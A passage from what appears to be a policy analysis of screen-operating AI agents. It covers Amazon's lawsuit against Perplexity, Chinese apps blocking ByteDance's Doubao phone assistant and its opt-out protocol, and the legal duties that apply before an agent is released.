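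Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended lawsuit at a hearing on 20 November. The judge suggested that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). The appeals court's reasoning could be inapplicable to such a claim, because an employee is not a customer using their own account. By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The case has not reached a final judgment.

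### The phone that Chinese apps refused

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, met broader resistance in China. On 1 December 2025, it and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, which included a preview of an assistant based on ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. The assistant could open an app, search for bubble tea, choose a shop and fill the basket, then leave the user to pay. It worked through the screen, so it needed no help from the app's developer.

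符 (2026), in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀*, describes what followed day by day. On 2 December, Tencent's messaging app WeChat began logging out some people who had used the assistant in it. The next day, ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. WeChat said it had taken no special action and that its existing security checks might have caused the logouts. On 5 December, ByteDance announced restrictions on using the assistant in financial apps, games and apps that pay users for activity.

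WeChat's explanation is plausible. Its fraud checks track how people swipe, scroll and pause, and an assistant's mechanical tapping can look like an account takeover, as Kenh14's *Chiếc điện thoại phơi bày hệ sinh thái phức tạp* explains. Some banking apps refused transactions until the user turned the assistant off. ByteDance said the assistant acted only with explicit consent and paused for passwords and payments, but a bank cannot easily verify that.

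ByteDance released the consumer version of Doubao Phone Assistant on 14 September 2026. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reported that it put more emphasis on stability than the preview. *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (TechNode, 2026) reported that control of other apps was still a beta feature. This time ByteDance published a protocol that lets developers declare all or part of an app off-limits to the agent. Signal's president wants Apple and Google to enforce a similar standard, but ByteDance, which makes the agent, runs this one itself.

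When the 30-day consultation ended on 14 October, 155 apps had refused, although Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* reported 151. The list included 66 from Tencent, 23 from the e-commerce group Alibaba, 14 from the video company Kuaishou and 11 from the delivery company Meituan. Those four groups account for almost three quarters of the refusals.

The security case is strongest for banks and payment apps. A mistaken share purchase can be impossible to undo, and a text message with a login code may appear while the assistant is reading the screen. 최 writes in *'14억의 AI비서' 中 더우바오 금융 앱 제한, 계좌 사고 우려에 제동* that it is also unclear whether the bank, the user, ByteDance or the phone maker should pay for a mistake. A Lawfare analysis, summarised in The Sentinel's *Fragmented apps, devices hinder agentic AI development in China*, also cites fears of fraud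 and data exposure, but adds that China's largest apps are closed systems that keep agents away from their data.

Commercial motives explain some of the other refusals better. Tencent blocked access to a music player as well as WeChat, and the rival chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi also refused access. Doubao had reached 77.2% of Chinese AI app users by August 2026. If those users ask it to shop for a phone or order dinner, shopping apps can no longer decide what customers see first. Tencent and Alibaba have not explained their refusals, and both are developing their own agents.

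Tencent's alternative has a safety advantage. Since June 2026, WeChat has let developers authorise an AI to use their services, including through purpose-built functions that avoid misclicks, as Apple's App Intents do. This arrangement also lets Tencent control which agents can access WeChat. The same software can therefore be both a safety measure and a commercial barrier, and knowing Tencent's motives is not enough to determine whether users are better off with it.

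By 21 October ByteDance was restricting the assistant in banking, payment, lending and other financial apps, whether or not their developers had objected. It planned to open other apps to the assistant in stages unless their developers refused, so a developer that had never heard of the protocol would be treated as having agreed. Developers could opt out at any time.

Amazon and the Chinese apps limited what assistants could do after release, but they did not make developers run more tests beforehand. These limits can still affect a release decision, because a developer earns less from releasing first if its assistant cannot use the most popular shop or messaging app.

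### What the law requires before a release

The laws in Amazon's case affect when developers release assistants by changing the legal risk of a release, though none of them requires a minimum period of testing. The Ninth Circuit's ruling lowered that risk by making a hacking claim less likely to succeed when the assistant works at a customer's request, but contract claims could raise it again.

The threat of damages under privacy law may also have little effect on a product team deciding whether to release next month, because damages can come years after the collection starts. In one case about a tracking setting, a jury ordered Google to pay $425.7 million for collection that went back eight years, and Google appealed. In a later case, filed on 27 November 2026, two users brought a proposed class action accusing Perplexity of collecting the addresses of websites they visited in Comet after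 they had turned that collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*.

Some laws impose duties before or at release. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they release it. Both laws deal mainly with severe, large-scale risks, and neither sets a maximum attack success rate for an agent that reads email. California's reporting requirement applies to new or substantially changed models, so a company that builds a more powerful assistant on a model it has already released, as OpenAI did with Dots, may not have to publish a new report.
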